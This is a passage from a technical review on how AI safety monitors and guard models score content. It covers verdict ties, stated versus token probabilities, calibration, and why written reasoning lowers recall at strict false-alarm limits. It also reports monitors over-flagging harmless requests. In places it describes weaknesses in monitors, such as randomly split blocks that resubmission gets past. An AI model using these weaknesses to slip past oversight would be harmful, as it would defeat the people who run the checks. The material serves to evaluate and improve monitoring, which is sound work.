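The end of the curve can explain a drop of this size. By convention, accuracy is 100% once the operator has discarded everything. Suppose all four replies agree in 80% of cases, and 70% of those cases are right. No threshold can separate these cases, and discarding some at random leaves the accuracy at 70%. But the straight line to the end of the curve climbs from 70% to 100%, which adds 0.8 × 0.3/2 = 0.12 to the area.

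Merdjanovska and colleagues are right to prefer steps here, but they also describe steps as the default for ROC curves, where the case for them is weaker. Joining ROC points with straight lines counts a tie between a harmful and a harmless case as half a win, while steps would count it as a loss. For the monitor with 200 harmful and 1,000 harmless cases, using steps would reduce the area under the curve for the three verdicts from 0.88 to 0.795.

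### Weighting the digits

When a model writes "95", it also assigns some probability to other digits, and these probabilities can break ties. Merdjanovska and colleagues replace the stated number with an average over the possible digits:

score = Σ 10d × P(tens digit = d) + Σ d × P(units digit = d),

where both sums run over the digits from 0 to 9. Take two replies that both read "95", with a probability of 0.8 for 5 and 0.2 for 0 as the units digit. In the first reply, the tens digit is 9 with probability 0.95 and 8 with probability 0.05, so the score is 89.5 + 4 = 93.5. In the second, those probabilities are 0.70 and 0.30, and the score is 87 + 4 = 91.

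The formula is an approximation because the units-digit probabilities are conditional on the tens digit the model actually wrote. It also works only for models that write numbers one digit at a time, and it cannot represent 100.

Digit weighting raised the number of distinct confidence values on the four datasets from between 8 and 12 to between 630 and 2,227. For the movie reviews, reaching 98% accuracy then required discarding about 28% of the labels instead of 40%. The average area under the accuracy-rejection curve, calculated with steps, rose from 0.713 to 0.736. The AUC for separating right labels from wrong ones rose less, from 0.661 to 0.670. Asking the model for its two most likely labels, with a confidence for each, gave a higher AUC of 0.689. Digit weighting therefore seems to help more by adding thresholds than by improving the order of the cases.

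Many closed services don't return the token probabilities that digit weighting needs, but their users can ask for the rating several times, with some randomness in the replies, and average the numbers. With four replies from Qwen3-32B, the share of ratings that fell on the five most common values dropped from 92% to 45%. The area under the ROC curve was 0.734, nearly the same as with digit weighting. Averaging four replies cost 6.8 times as much as asking for the label alone, while digit weighting cost 1.7 times as much.

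### Does a different scale help?

Dai and Wang varied the scale and measured the effect on meta-d′, which expresses, in units of d′, how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. They compared five scales, running from 0 to 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100, on their six models and one more. The 0–20 scale gave the highest meta-d′ for all seven models and the 0–5 scale the lowest. Moving from 0–100 to 0–20 raised the ratio of meta-d′ to d′ by 0.03 for GPT-5.2 (from 0.92 to 0.95) and by 0.05 to 0.08 for the others.

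Raising the lower end of the scale to 20 made little difference. On a scale from 60 to 100, the ratio fell for every model, to 0.69 for GPT-5.2 and 0.43 for the weakest one. The models kept rounding when the range was unusual. On a scale from 0 to 73, at least 71% of each model's ratings were multiples of five. On a scale from 3 to 38, between 9% and 21% of the ratings were clearly outside the range.

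Some of these effects may come from the way Dai and Wang calculated meta-d′. They rescaled all ratings to run from 0 to 1 and counted a rating as high confidence if it exceeded 0.9 (or 0.95, in a second version). A rating of 95 exceeds 0.9 on the 0–100 scale, but on the 60–100 scale it becomes (95 − 60)/40 = 0.875 and doesn't. Both 19 and 20 count as high on the 0–20 scale, but only 10 does on the 0–10 scale. The cutoff divides the ratings at a different place on each scale, and this alone can change meta-d′ unless the equal-variance model holds. A curve over all cutoffs would avoid the problem, but Dai and Wang leave that to future work.

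Three studies of LLM judges also compared scales:

- Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared six judges with twelve human raters on 150 items.
- Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, had ten models rate the toxicity and sentiment of sentences, using four scales and three lengths of prompt.
- Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, tried thirteen scoring ranges, mostly with GPT-5-mini as the judge.

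The results don't point to one best scale:

| Study | Measure | Result by scale |
|---|---|---|
| Dai and Wang | Ratio of meta-d′ to d′, GPT-5.2 (higher is better) | 0–20: 0.95; 0–100: 0.92; 0–10: 0.90; 0–5: 0.84 |
| Merdjanovska and colleagues | Area under the accuracy-rejection curve, Qwen3-32B (higher is better) | 0–9: 0.716; 0–100: 0.713 |
| Li and colleagues | Agreement with the average human rating (higher is better) | 0–5: 0.853; 0–100: 0.840; 0–10: 0.805 |
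| Vaugrante and Hagendorff | Average error in points on a 1–7 scale (lower is better) | 0–1 and 0–100: 0.44; 1–7 and −3 to 3: 0.55 |
| Kim and colleagues | Share of scores more than 10 points out of 100 away from the 0–5 score | 0–10: 10%; 0–100: 11%; 0.74–1.48: 24% |

Results differ most for the 0–5 scale, which did best in Li and colleagues' study and worst in Dai and Wang's. But Li and colleagues allowed fractions on every scale, so their 0–5 scale had more than six levels, and they tested the range of the numbers rather than how many levels a judge needs. Their measure of agreement is also lower when a judge is consistently half a point too high, which wouldn't matter to an operator who sets the threshold on labeled cases. On the toxicity items, of which there were only 25, agreement was 0.862 for the 0–5 scale and about 0.83 for the other two.

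Vaugrante and Hagendorff found a small advantage for finer scales. Part of it comes from rounding, because the average human ratings are fractional and a judge on a seven-point scale must give a whole number. Their clearest finding on toxicity is that judges using a scale from −3 to 3 overrated it by 0.31 points on average, probably because they treated 0 as "neutral" instead of the middle of the scale. Longer prompts that explained the scale reduced the error. Switching among the other scales changed the toxicity ratings by only 0.07 points on average.

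The thirteen ranges show that a model's rescaled scores can shift when its usual numbers don't fit the scale. On the 0–5 scale, GPT-5-mini gave the top score in 79% of 2,284 evaluations, but on a scale from 6.2 to 7.2, its most common score was 7.0, which rescales to 80 out of 100. Telling the judge to give the maximum to a fully correct answer nearly eliminated this discrepancy on math problems but left most of it on open-ended chat requests.

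A shift like this doesn't necessarily make a judge worse at ranking cases, but it means an operator can't convert a threshold between scales by arithmetic. For example, a threshold of 90 on a 0–100 scale may flag quite different cases from a threshold of 18 on a 0–20 scale. None of the five studies measured the hit rate for harmful cases at a fixed false-alarm rate, so they give little reason to prefer one ordinary scale over another for a monitor.

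### The false-alarm floor

How many values a monitor uses matters less than which cases share a value. If a monitor gives 90% of harmless cases the same 2% chance of harm, operators with a strict threshold lose nothing, because they wouldn't flag any of these cases anyway. Ties at the top of the scale are a problem because operators have to flag either all of the tied cases or none of them.

Suppose a monitor calls 4% of harmless cases and 60% of harmful cases unsafe with 95% confidence, the highest value it uses. A threshold at 95% flags all of these cases, for a false-alarm rate of 4% and a hit rate (recall) of 60%. A higher threshold flags nothing, and a lower one flags at least as many cases. No threshold gives a false-alarm rate between 0 and 4%, so the monitor's recall at a 1% false-alarm rate is zero.

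As with the "block" cases of the three-verdict monitor, the operator can get around this by flagging a random part of the tied group. If a share q of harmless cases and a share h of harmful cases have the top value, and the operator can tolerate a false-alarm rate α below q, then

recall = h × α/q.

In the example this is 0.60 × 0.01/0.04 = 0.15. Software that joins the ROC points with straight lines reports the same 15%, although no threshold produces it.

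Random splitting is a reasonable way to choose cases for human review, but it works poorly for blocking because users can resubmit blocked requests. If the monitor blocks a random quarter of the top group, with an independent draw each time, at least one of three attempts would get through 98% of the time. A better approach is to break the ties with a second signal, such as digit weighting, after checking on labeled cases that it tends to rank the harmful ones first.

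Testers should also say how they treat ties. *Iris Content Guard* (2026), which compares guard models at a 5% false-alarm limit, keeps tied cases together and uses the lowest threshold that flags no more than 5% of safe items, so a model with many ties may flag fewer than 5%. A few hundred harmless cases are enough for a first check of the floor. If none of 300 receives the top value, the true share that would receive it is below 1% with about 95% confidence.

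Guard models can avoid most ties by using the probability of their first token as the score, as *TWGuard* (2026) does. This works less well if the model writes out its reasoning before the verdict. *Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026), a study of fact-checking judges, examined 279 such replies from the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b and found that the probability of the verdict word was never below 0.99998. *Iris Content Guard* likewise reports that the scores of reasoning models tend to lie close to 0 or 1. Rounding such scores to three decimals would create many ties, so an operator should store the unrounded log-probabilities.

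### Does "warn" work as a middle level?

Three verdicts give two useful thresholds only if the monitor uses the middle verdict, and Xu's study suggests that it may not. The judges in that study compared claims with evidence and could answer that the evidence supports the claim, refutes it, conflicts or is insufficient. Four recent models answered "supports" or "refutes" on 21% to 48% of the 150 claims that the dataset labels as conflicting, and on 9% to 29% of the 35 claims with insufficient evidence.

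The prompt had strongly encouraged the "conflicting" verdict with a list of conditions for using it, instructions not to reduce a conflict to one side, and three worked examples. When Xu used a prompt that only named the four labels, the models picked a side on 59% to 64% of the conflicting claims.

The models often recognized the conflict when asked about it directly. In a fresh conversation, GPT-5.6 Terra found both supporting and refuting evidence for 29 of the 44 conflicting claims where it had picked a side, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so for 28 of 45. Some of the remaining disagreement may come from errors in the dataset's labels, since Xu planned an independent check of them but didn't complete it.

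Majority voting can also remove middle verdicts. Xu examined 27 conflicting claims on which a panel of three models picked a side. On 13 of them, one model had chosen an undecided verdict and the other two outvoted it.

"Warn" is not quite the same kind of answer as "conflicting". It is a step on a scale of severity, and a monitor can choose it without any conflict in the evidence. Still, a monitor that avoids the middle would give its operator less choice. Suppose the monitor with 200 harmful and 1,000 harmless cases used "warn" half as often and moved the other cases to "block" or "allow":

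| | Harmful: block / warn / allow | Harmless: block / warn / allow | ROC points (FA, H) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 120 / 50 / 30 | 30 / 120 / 850 | (0.03, 0.60) and (0.15, 0.85) |
| Fewer warnings | 135 / 25 / 40 | 50 / 60 / 890 | (0.05, 0.675) and (0.11, 0.80) |

All four points lie almost exactly on the same smooth curve, so the monitor discriminates as well as before. But the two thresholds are closer together, and the lowest false-alarm rate above zero has risen from 3% to 5%.

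Xu's comparison of prompts suggests defining "warn" by specific conditions and giving examples of it. Another remedy is to use the probability of the middle label even when the model doesn't choose it. For guard models with the labels "safe", "controversial" and "unsafe", *Iris Content Guard* calculates a loose score from the probability of "unsafe" alone and a strict score that adds the probability of "controversial". Using label probabilities is unlikely to help with a model that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. In the 57 replies in which gpt-oss-120b picked a side on a conflicting claim, "conflicting" was never among the twenty most likely tokens for the verdict.

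## Which ranks harmful cases better: verdicts, stated probabilities or token probabilities?

If a monitor always writes the more probable verdict word, it flags a case exactly when the token probability p(unsafe) is above 0.5. The token probability therefore contains all the information in the verdict, and it may also rank cases that share a verdict. By contrast, the model writes a stated probability as a separate piece of text, and it may rank cases better or worse than the verdict does.

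A direct test would ask one monitor for verdicts and, separately, for probabilities of harm on the same cases, then compare hit rates at the same false-alarm rate. The two closest studies, *Safety-Flag* and *Reasoning's Razor*, instead compare stated confidence with token probability. Both ask for a verdict together with confidence in that verdict. A harm score made from the two normally ranks every case judged unsafe above every case judged safe, so a threshold at the boundary between them gives the same hit rate and false-alarm rate as the verdict. The score can add thresholds on either side of that boundary, but it can't show that the verdict was the worse signal.

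The gap between verdicts and token probabilities can look very large. In *Auditing the Judge* (Gulati and Wunder, 2026), three open models judged their own answers to grade-school math problems. The AUC for separating right answers from wrong ones rose from 0.703 with verdicts to 0.848 with token probabilities for Gemma 3 12B, from 0.582 to 0.873 for Qwen2.5 7B, and from 0.545 to 0.697 for Llama 3.1 8B. Much of this gap may arise because AUC penalizes coarse scales. In the equal-variance model, a judge that rejects 17% of wrong answers and 0.5% of right ones has an AUC of 0.58 for its verdicts and 0.87 for the evidence behind them. These values match Qwen's, so its verdicts may simply have been too lenient.

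### Safety-Flag: calibration and error ranking disagree

*Safety-Flag*, a July 2026 benchmark by Hu, puts seven existing safety datasets into one format. Each dataset contributes 198 to 200 items, about half of them harmful. The material ranges from jailbreak prompts to insults in dialogue and descriptions of immoral acts. The model chooses whether to (A) flag the content or (B) not flag it, and rates its confidence from 1 to 10. The token-based confidence is the larger of the two options' token probabilities.

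Hu used two measures to compare these kinds of confidence:

- Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the verdicts into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins.
- The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) is the average error rate among the verdicts an operator keeps, as the operator sends more and more of the least confident ones to human review. Confidence that carried no information would give an AURC equal to the overall error rate.

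Lower is better for both. The results for the six general-purpose models were:

| Model | False-alarm rate | Miss rate | ECE: stated / token | AURC: stated / token | AURC: verdict alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.088 / 0.126 | 0.067 / 0.048 | 0.110 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.105 / 0.168 | 0.097 / 0.082 | 0.124 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.086 / 0.195 | 0.102 / 0.096 | 0.182 |
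| Mistral-7B | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.166 / 0.197 | 0.152 / 0.137 | 0.192 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.10 | 0.54 | 0.040 / 0.127 | 0.305 / 0.246 | 0.249 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.189 / 0.368 | 0.329 / 0.300 | 0.427 |

For all six models, stated confidence was better calibrated than token probability, but token probability ranked errors better. A third signal, agreement among five sampled answers, had the highest AURC for every model except OLMo, where it practically tied with stated confidence.

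The calibration advantage of stated confidence is easy to remove with temperature scaling, which divides the log-odds of "flag" by a constant that the operator fits on labeled cases. For Mistral-7B the constant was 5.7, which turns a token probability of 99% into 69%. After scaling, the calibration error of the token probabilities on held-out items fell to between 0.035 and 0.118, lower than that of uncorrected stated confidence for every model except OLMo. Scaling doesn't change how the token probabilities rank the cases.

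Token probability has a fairly small ranking advantage over stated confidence. For Qwen2.5-7B, the AURC was 0.102 for stated confidence and 0.096 for token probability (95% interval 0.079 to 0.116). Both signals cover the same items, so a paired interval for the difference could be narrower, but Hu reports only separate intervals. Stated confidence also has only ten levels, and the many ties this creates may explain part of the gap.

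The last column of the table is calculated from the error rates, not taken from Hu. It assumes that the operator knows only which verdict is more reliable, keeps those verdicts longest, and chooses at random among cases with the same verdict. Stated confidence did better than this for five of the six models, so it carried information beyond the verdict. The exception was OLMo, which was right in about 82% of its flags but only about 63% of its decisions not to flag. Sorting its cases by verdict alone gives an AURC of 0.249, well below the 0.305 from its stated confidence and about the same as with token probability.

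AURC measures how well a model's confidence separates its errors from its correct answers, which isn't the same as ranking cases by harm. If a model's bias toward (A) adds the same amount to the log-odds of "flag" in every case, the order of the cases by harm stays the same. But different cases now have a "flag" probability near 50%, so the order by confidence changes, and so does the AURC. A model with a strong bias could therefore have a poor AURC and still rank harmful cases well.

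Some models leaned strongly toward one verdict. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of harmless items and missed 8% of harmful ones, while OLMo-2-7B flagged 10% and missed 54%. Llama flags much more readily but also discriminates less well. Its average rates give a d′ of about 0.40, against 1.19 for OLMo.

These profiles depend partly on the option letters. When Hu exchanged (A) and (B), Llama's false-alarm rate on XSTest, a set of prompts that test for excessive caution, fell from 97% to 33%. OLMo's false-alarm rate on the moral-judgment items rose from 3% to 73%. Exchanging the letters changed the direction of the errors in four of twelve combinations of model and dataset, while rewording the instructions and keeping the letters changed it in one. Anyone who reads token probabilities from option letters should test both orders.

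The benchmark also covers four guard models: Llama Guard 3, WildGuard, ShieldGemma and Aegis. Their average false-alarm rates ranged from 4% to 19%, compared with 33% for the general models, but Llama Guard 3 missed 35% of harmful items and ShieldGemma missed 50%. ShieldGemma's policy covers only four types of harm, which puts many of its misses outside its intended use. WildGuard and Aegis had the lowest AURCs of the four, 0.069 and 0.083, but their training data overlapped with the benchmarks of the same names. Hu read only token probabilities from the guards, so these results don't cover stated confidence.

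*Safety-Flag* is too small to measure the strict end of the ROC curve well. It has about 700 harmless items in total, so a false-alarm rate of 1% is seven cases, and only one within a single dataset. The AUC can also mislead about the strict end, because it averages over the whole curve. In the math study, Gulati and Wunder compared the judge's token probability with a probe, a small classifier that they trained on the model's internal activations. For Qwen2.5 7B, the AUCs were similar, at 0.873 for the token probability and 0.858 for the probe. But when reviewers could check only the 5% of answers with the lowest scores, the probe caught 40% of the errors and the token probability 31%.

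### Recall at 1% false alarms

Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning's Razor*, measured the strict end directly. They gave the open reasoning model QwQ-32B nine sets of prompts and replies from public safety benchmarks and asked for "Safe" or "Unsafe" with a confidence from 0 to 100. They ran every case with written reasoning and without it, and computed recall at 1% false alarms from both the token probability and the stated number. The table shows six of the nine sets and the weighted average of all nine, in percent:

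| Test set | No reasoning: token | No reasoning: stated | Reasoning: token | Reasoning: stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest (replies) | 94.9 | 0.0 | 73.1 | 42.3 |
| WildGuard (prompts) | 54.1 | 35.4 | 33.4 | 36.6 |
| ToxicChat | 46.8 | 25.8 | 25.8 | 28.3 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 23.2 | 5.2 | 6.7 | 29.0 |
| BeaverTails | 20.0 | 0.0 | 7.7 | 0.0 |
| HarmBench | 10.6 | 0.0 | 6.2 | 0.0 |
| Average of all nine | 30.6 | 10.0 | 16.8 | 15.5 |

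When monitors answered without reasoning, token probability ranked harmful cases better than stated confidence on all nine sets. When they reasoned first, its average lead shrank to about one percentage point, and stated confidence did better on three sets. The evidence for using token probabilities is therefore strong for monitors that answer immediately but weak for those that reason first.

The zeros probably reflect the false-alarm floor, with more than 1% of harmless cases sharing the top rating. Chegini and colleagues conclude that stated confidence "fails catastrophically" at strict limits. That is true for an operator who sets a simple threshold, but the zeros don't show that the ratings are uninformative.

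The prompt may also have put stated confidence at a disadvantage. It defines the number as confidence that the classification is correct, but its two examples are "Safe" with 92 and "Unsafe" with 15. A model that is only 15% confident in "Unsafe" should answer "Safe". Both examples make more sense if the number is the probability that the text is safe. A model that followed the examples would therefore give its lowest numbers to the most clearly harmful cases.

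Despite the differences in recall, the two scores ranked the cases similarly overall. Chegini and colleagues report average rank correlations of 0.86 without reasoning and 0.81 with it. Correlations this high can come mainly from agreement about the verdict. If two scores agree on which half of the cases is unsafe and order the cases within each half independently, their rank correlation is already 0.75. Recall at 1% false alarms, however, depends on the order among the most suspicious cases.

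Label errors also matter more at this end. If 2% of the cases labeled harmless are actually harmful, a good monitor will give them high scores, and they alone can exceed the 1% limit. Some of these datasets probably contain such errors. Hu had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 relabel 25 items from Aegis. Their chance-corrected agreement was 0.68 and 0.61 with the original labels, and 0.91 with each other. Low recall on a public benchmark may therefore be partly due to errors in its labels.

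### How written reasoning changes the token probability

Reasoning also hurt models other than QwQ-32B. On the safety data, it lowered the token probability's average recall at 1% false alarms for all nine models tested. One was a version of Llama that Chegini and colleagues trained for safety classification, whose recall fell from 40.0% to 13.8%. Accuracy rose for seven of the nine, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would usually have preferred the reasoning version.

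To see how this happens, Chegini and colleagues interrupted the model's reasoning after each token and measured the probability of "unsafe" at that point. One harmless request asked for a script for a one-minute video about making money with AI tools. The probability started at 9%, climbed as the model began to list objections, and reached 99% after it wrote that some viewers may be vulnerable to get-rich-quick schemes.

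The average probability across all false alarms also rose steadily. Selecting only false alarms produces part of this rise, because a harmless case that starts with a low probability can only become a false alarm if its probability goes up. The scores of all cases are better evidence. With reasoning, most of the specially trained model's scores lay below 0.1 or above 0.9, as did most of its scores for cases it got wrong. Without reasoning, more of the scores lay between 0.3 and 0.7, especially for cases it got wrong.

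A short formula explains the pattern. For a case x, the overall chance of the verdict "unsafe" is an average over all the reasoning texts r that the model might write:

p(unsafe | x) = Σ P(r | x) × p(unsafe | x, r)

Suppose 70% of the reasoning texts the model could write conclude that the request is harmful and 30% that it's harmless. Once the model has written one of them, the verdict is nearly determined, so p(unsafe | x, r) is close to 1 or 0. A token probability read after the reasoning therefore mostly reflects the conclusion of that one text rather than the 70/30 split. To estimate the 70%, an operator would have to run the monitor several times and count the verdicts.

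Reasoning lowers recall by changing the order of scores near the top, where some harmless cases end up above most of the harmful ones. If it moved every score toward 0 or 1 but kept the order, the ROC points would stay where they were. Chegini and colleagues show this by plotting log-odds, which spread out scores close to 0 and 1. With reasoning, the distribution for harmless cases has a longer upper tail, and a 1% false-positive limit pushes the threshold far up into it.

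In the tail, the score can rank flagged cases no better than chance. Chegini and colleagues report results for QwQ-32B with reasoning on HarmBench, using a plain prompt that doesn't ask for confidence. The model flagged 92.7% of harmful cases and 20.1% of harmless ones. Keeping about one in twenty of these flags at random would catch 4.6% of harmful cases at a 1% false-alarm rate. Thresholding the token probability caught only 1.5% at the same rate. It also did worse than random choice on two other sets, and slightly to moderately better on most of the rest.

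With reasoning, that plain prompt gave an average recall of 8.1%, about half the 16.8% from the prompt that also asked for confidence. Without reasoning, the two prompts gave nearly the same recall, 31.7% and 30.6%. Asking for a confidence rating may therefore change the token probability of a monitor that reasons, so a tester comparing the two should take both from the same reply.

Other changes to the prompt helped less than turning reasoning off:

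- Chegini and colleagues told QwQ-32B to answer "unsafe" only if it was at least 90% certain. With reasoning, recall on ToxicChat rose from 21.5% to 40.1%, but the version without reasoning still did better.
- They had Llama-3-8B list reasons on both sides before deciding, to test whether one-sided arguments were to blame. Recall on AegisSafety rose from 15.9% to about 21%, compared with 44.0% without reasoning.

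Reasoning can also help. Chegini and colleagues ran the same comparison on hallucination detection, where the model decides whether a source text supports an answer. On questions about COVID-19, reasoning raised QwQ-32B's recall at 1% false alarms from 26.6% to 70.6%. Its verdicts after reasoning had a false-alarm rate of only 2.4% on these questions, so a 1% limit excluded few of the cases it had flagged. On the safety sets, the false-alarm rates of verdicts after reasoning were between 5% and 32%.

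This suggests comparing the false-alarm rate of a new monitor's verdicts after reasoning with the operator's limit. If the rate is already close to the limit, the order of the flagged cases matters little. If it is many times the limit, the operator needs a signal that ranks the flagged cases well, and the token probability after reasoning may not rank them well.

One comparison in *Safety-Flag* favors reasoning. In Hu's test, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained on another model's reasoning, had an AURC of 0.121, against 0.300 for the original, and a false-alarm rate of 17% instead of 85%. This shows that a reasoning model can be the better monitor for an operator with a looser limit on false alarms. It is consistent with reasoning doing worse at a 1% false-alarm rate, because AURC averages over all levels of review and the extra training also changed the model in other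 ways.

### Averaging the scores with and without reasoning

Chegini and colleagues propose running the monitor twice, once with reasoning and once without, and averaging the two token probabilities. On the hallucination data, QwQ-32B's recall at a 1% false-alarm rate was 51.8% without reasoning, 39.2% with reasoning and 58.0% with the averaged probabilities. For a version of DeepSeek-R1, the corresponding figures were 51.3%, 35.0% and 55.9%.

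The average works almost like a two-step sort. If the score after reasoning is close to 0 or 1, the averages look like this:

| Score after reasoning | Score without reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.60 |
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.10 |

The combination uses the verdict after reasoning to place each case in one half of the scale, and the score without reasoning to order the cases within each half. This keeps the accuracy of the reasoned verdict and replaces its poor ranking of the flagged cases with a better one.

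On the safety data, the gain mostly disappears. Compared with the score without reasoning, the average had higher recall for three of the five standard models that Chegini and colleagues tested, by at most 1.3 percentage points, and lower recall for the other two, by up to 3.1 points. The average still recovered most of the recall lost with reasoning. For Qwen2.5-32B, recall was 24.1% with reasoning, 36.1% without it and 33.0% for the average, while accuracy was 81.8%, 80.5% and 82.2%. A second call without reasoning is therefore useful mainly to an operator who wants reasoned verdicts anyway. An operator who cares only about recall at a strict limit could make just the call without reasoning, at a much lower cost.

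### Near-binary scores without reasoning

Token probabilities can be extreme even when the model answers with a single word. Liu and Zhao (2026), in *Memory Is a Derivation*, had models check whether earlier conversations supported the notes an AI agent had saved about them. The task has the same format as a safety monitor's, with a yes-or-no verdict and a score from the probabilities of those two words, though it isn't about safety.

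For Gemma-4-31B, between 84% and 99% of the scores were as extreme as the software could record, because the losing word wasn't among the 100 most probable tokens. Liu and Zhao then recovered the exact probability of the losing word for 120 of Gemma's replies. The median was about one in ten billion, and using the exact values changed none of the 120 decisions. They concluded that the scores of Gemma and Llama-3.3-70B "cannot support a tuned threshold" and used both models' plain verdicts instead.

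Suppose that out of 1,000 harmless cases, a monitor gives 80 a score above 0.999, 915 a score below 0.001 and only 5 a score in between. Raising the threshold from 0.001 to 0.999 lowers the false-alarm rate only from 8.5% to 8.0%. To reach 1%, the threshold must fall among the top 80 scores. Telling those scores apart requires log-odds at full precision, and it helps only if their order reflects harm.

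Log-odds at full precision can sometimes rank cases usefully even when the probabilities cluster near 1. Liu and Zhao did tune a threshold for a third model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, although in one set of 400 cases only 2 had log-odds between −1 and 1. The tuned threshold reduced the share of unsupported notes the model accepted from 96% to 99% with the plain verdict to between 77% and 85%, depending on the prompt and the evidence it saw. It still accepted about 90% of the supported notes. An operator should therefore test the log-odds on labeled cases before giving up on them. Users of commercial APIs often can't run this test. According to Gulati and Wunder, one such service returns only the 20 most probable tokens, which may not include the less likely verdict word if its probability is one in ten billion.

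### Calibration of guard models

In *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2025), Hongfu Liu and colleagues audited nine guard models on twelve benchmarks and found that they were overconfident, giving scores that were too extreme. The models were also overconfident under jailbreak attacks and when the replies came from different models. Liu and colleagues tested corrections such as temperature scaling.

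Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) report in *Safety Reconstructed* that newer guards still have the problem. Of the guards they compared, Qwen3Guard ranked harmful cases best on average, but its calibration error was 0.138, against 0.088 for their own model, LLaDA-Guard. Qwen3Guard also made more errors with over 90% confidence. When they revealed prompts to the guards a little at a time, Qwen3Guard and WildGuard often jumped from a low score to near certainty at a single suspicious phrase.

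LLaDA-Guard gets its score in a different way. It hides parts of the text and measures how well it can predict them, first on the assumption that the text is unsafe and then on the assumption that it is safe:

score = log p(text | unsafe) − log p(text | safe)

This is a log-likelihood ratio, the recommended measure of evidence in signal detection theory. It uses many words of the text instead of the probability of a single verdict word. The scores were better calibrated and rose more gradually as the prompt appeared, but they didn't rank cases better. Lek and colleagues measured ranking by the area under the precision-recall curve, which was 0.927 for LLaDA-Guard and 0.941 for the largest Qwen3Guard.

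Qwen3Guard's poor calibration is a minor defect for an operator with labeled cases. On ToxicChat, it ranked cases better than LLaDA-Guard, with an area of 0.90 compared with 0.85, but its F1 score (which combines precision and recall) at the default threshold of 0.5 was lower, at 0.69 compared with 0.78. Choosing a threshold on labeled cases would probably remove much of this disadvantage. An operator who has to use the default would do better with LLaDA-Guard on this dataset.

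### Evidence from 2026 models

The comparisons of token and stated confidence on safety data used open models released between 2023 and early 2025, none with more than 32 billion parameters. The comparison can't be run on many newer models. Hu also tested GPT-5.4 mini, which had a false-alarm rate of 10% and a miss rate of 19%. Its API hides the token probabilities, so cases can be ranked only by the verdict or by a stated confidence.

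*Beyond Hard Labels* (Wang and Li, 2026; not the Wang and Li who developed OpenGuardrails) compares probabilities with labels from the same replies, using newer models. Wang and Li asked GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3-32B, with reasoning switched off, to state a probability for each possible category of a text. The texts were news sentences, online comments that might contain hate speech, and reports of protests. Each reply's most probable category became its label. Wang and Li then used either the probabilities or the labels to estimate statistical relationships, such as how the share of hate speech differs between platforms, and measured the error against estimates from human labels.

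When the models' output replaced the human labels, the stated probabilities gave smaller errors than the models' own labels in five of nine combinations of model and dataset, about what chance would produce. When *Beyond Hard Labels* used a sample of human labels to correct the estimates, the probabilities gave smaller errors in all nine. On hate speech, with a method that learned the correction from the sample, using probabilities instead of the models' labels reduced the error by 1% for GPT-5.6 Luna, 3% for Claude Sonnet 5 and less than 1% for Qwen3-32B. With a simpler correction, the reductions were 4% to 15%.

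These models' stated probabilities therefore contain some information that a single label discards, at least about how human raters would judge the text. The study doesn't show how much that information would improve a monitor, because it measures the error of group comparisons instead of hit rates at a fixed false-alarm rate. Its labels also come from the probabilities, and a separate request for a verdict might produce different, possibly better labels.

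Hu released every model's verdict and stated confidence for each item, so anyone can check whether GPT-5.4 mini's confidence ranks harmful cases above harmless ones among the items it flagged. If it does, an operator could use the confidence ratings to lower the false-alarm rate from 10% and lose fewer harmful cases than by dropping flags at random. Testing whether a probability of harm beats the verdict at the 10% rate would require a new run with a prompt that asks only for the probability.

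## Does the verdict contain information that the stated probability leaves out?

Comparing the AUCs of the verdict and the stated probability shows which one ranks cases better on its own. It doesn't show whether using both would rank cases better than using either alone. The two can have the same AUC because they contain the same information, or because each misranks cases that the other ranks correctly.

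Suppose a monitor returns a stated probability and a verdict for 200 harmful and 6,000 harmless cases. It rates 300 cases 0.95, of which 150 are harmful. Among these 300, it says "block" for 120 harmful and 60 harmless cases and "warn" for the rest. Another 200 cases get a rating of 0.70, and all the others get 0.05 and an "allow". The table shows how many cases in each group are harmful:

| Stated probability | "Block" | "Warn" |
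|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 120 of 180 (67%) | 30 of 120 (25%) |
| 0.70 | 20 of 50 (40%) | 15 of 150 (10%) |

An operator who sees only the stated probability can't tell the 300 cases at 0.95 apart. The verdict helps distinguish them, because harm is 67% likely after "block" and 25% likely after "warn".

Adding the verdict barely changes the AUC, which is 0.944 for the number, 0.948 for the verdict and 0.950 for a ranking that uses both. But at a 1% false-alarm rate, the operator can flag only 60 harmless cases. Flagging everything at 0.95 would produce 150 false alarms, so an operator using only the number would have to flag a random subset of those cases, which would catch 30% of all harmful cases. Flagging only the cases with both 0.95 and "block" produces 60 false alarms and catches 60%. This problem is well known in medical statistics, where *Improving the Estimation of Prediction Increment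 Measures in Logistic and Survival Analysis* notes that a statistically significant new predictor often fails to raise the AUC much, especially if the AUC is already high.

### The conditional-independence test

The verdict adds nothing if, among cases with the same stated probability, harm is equally common after every verdict:

P(harm | probability, verdict) = P(harm | probability)

Statisticians call this conditional independence. Recalibrating the stated probability can't produce it in the example, because the 300 cases rated 0.95 would still share one value.

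With many different ratings, a tester can check for conditional independence by comparing two nested models:

1. Divide the labeled cases into folds, keeping all replies about the same case together.
2. Leave out one fold and use the others to fit a model that predicts harm from the stated probability.
3. Fit another model to the same folds, this time with both the probability and the verdict.
4. Compare the errors of the two models on the fold left out, then repeat for every fold.

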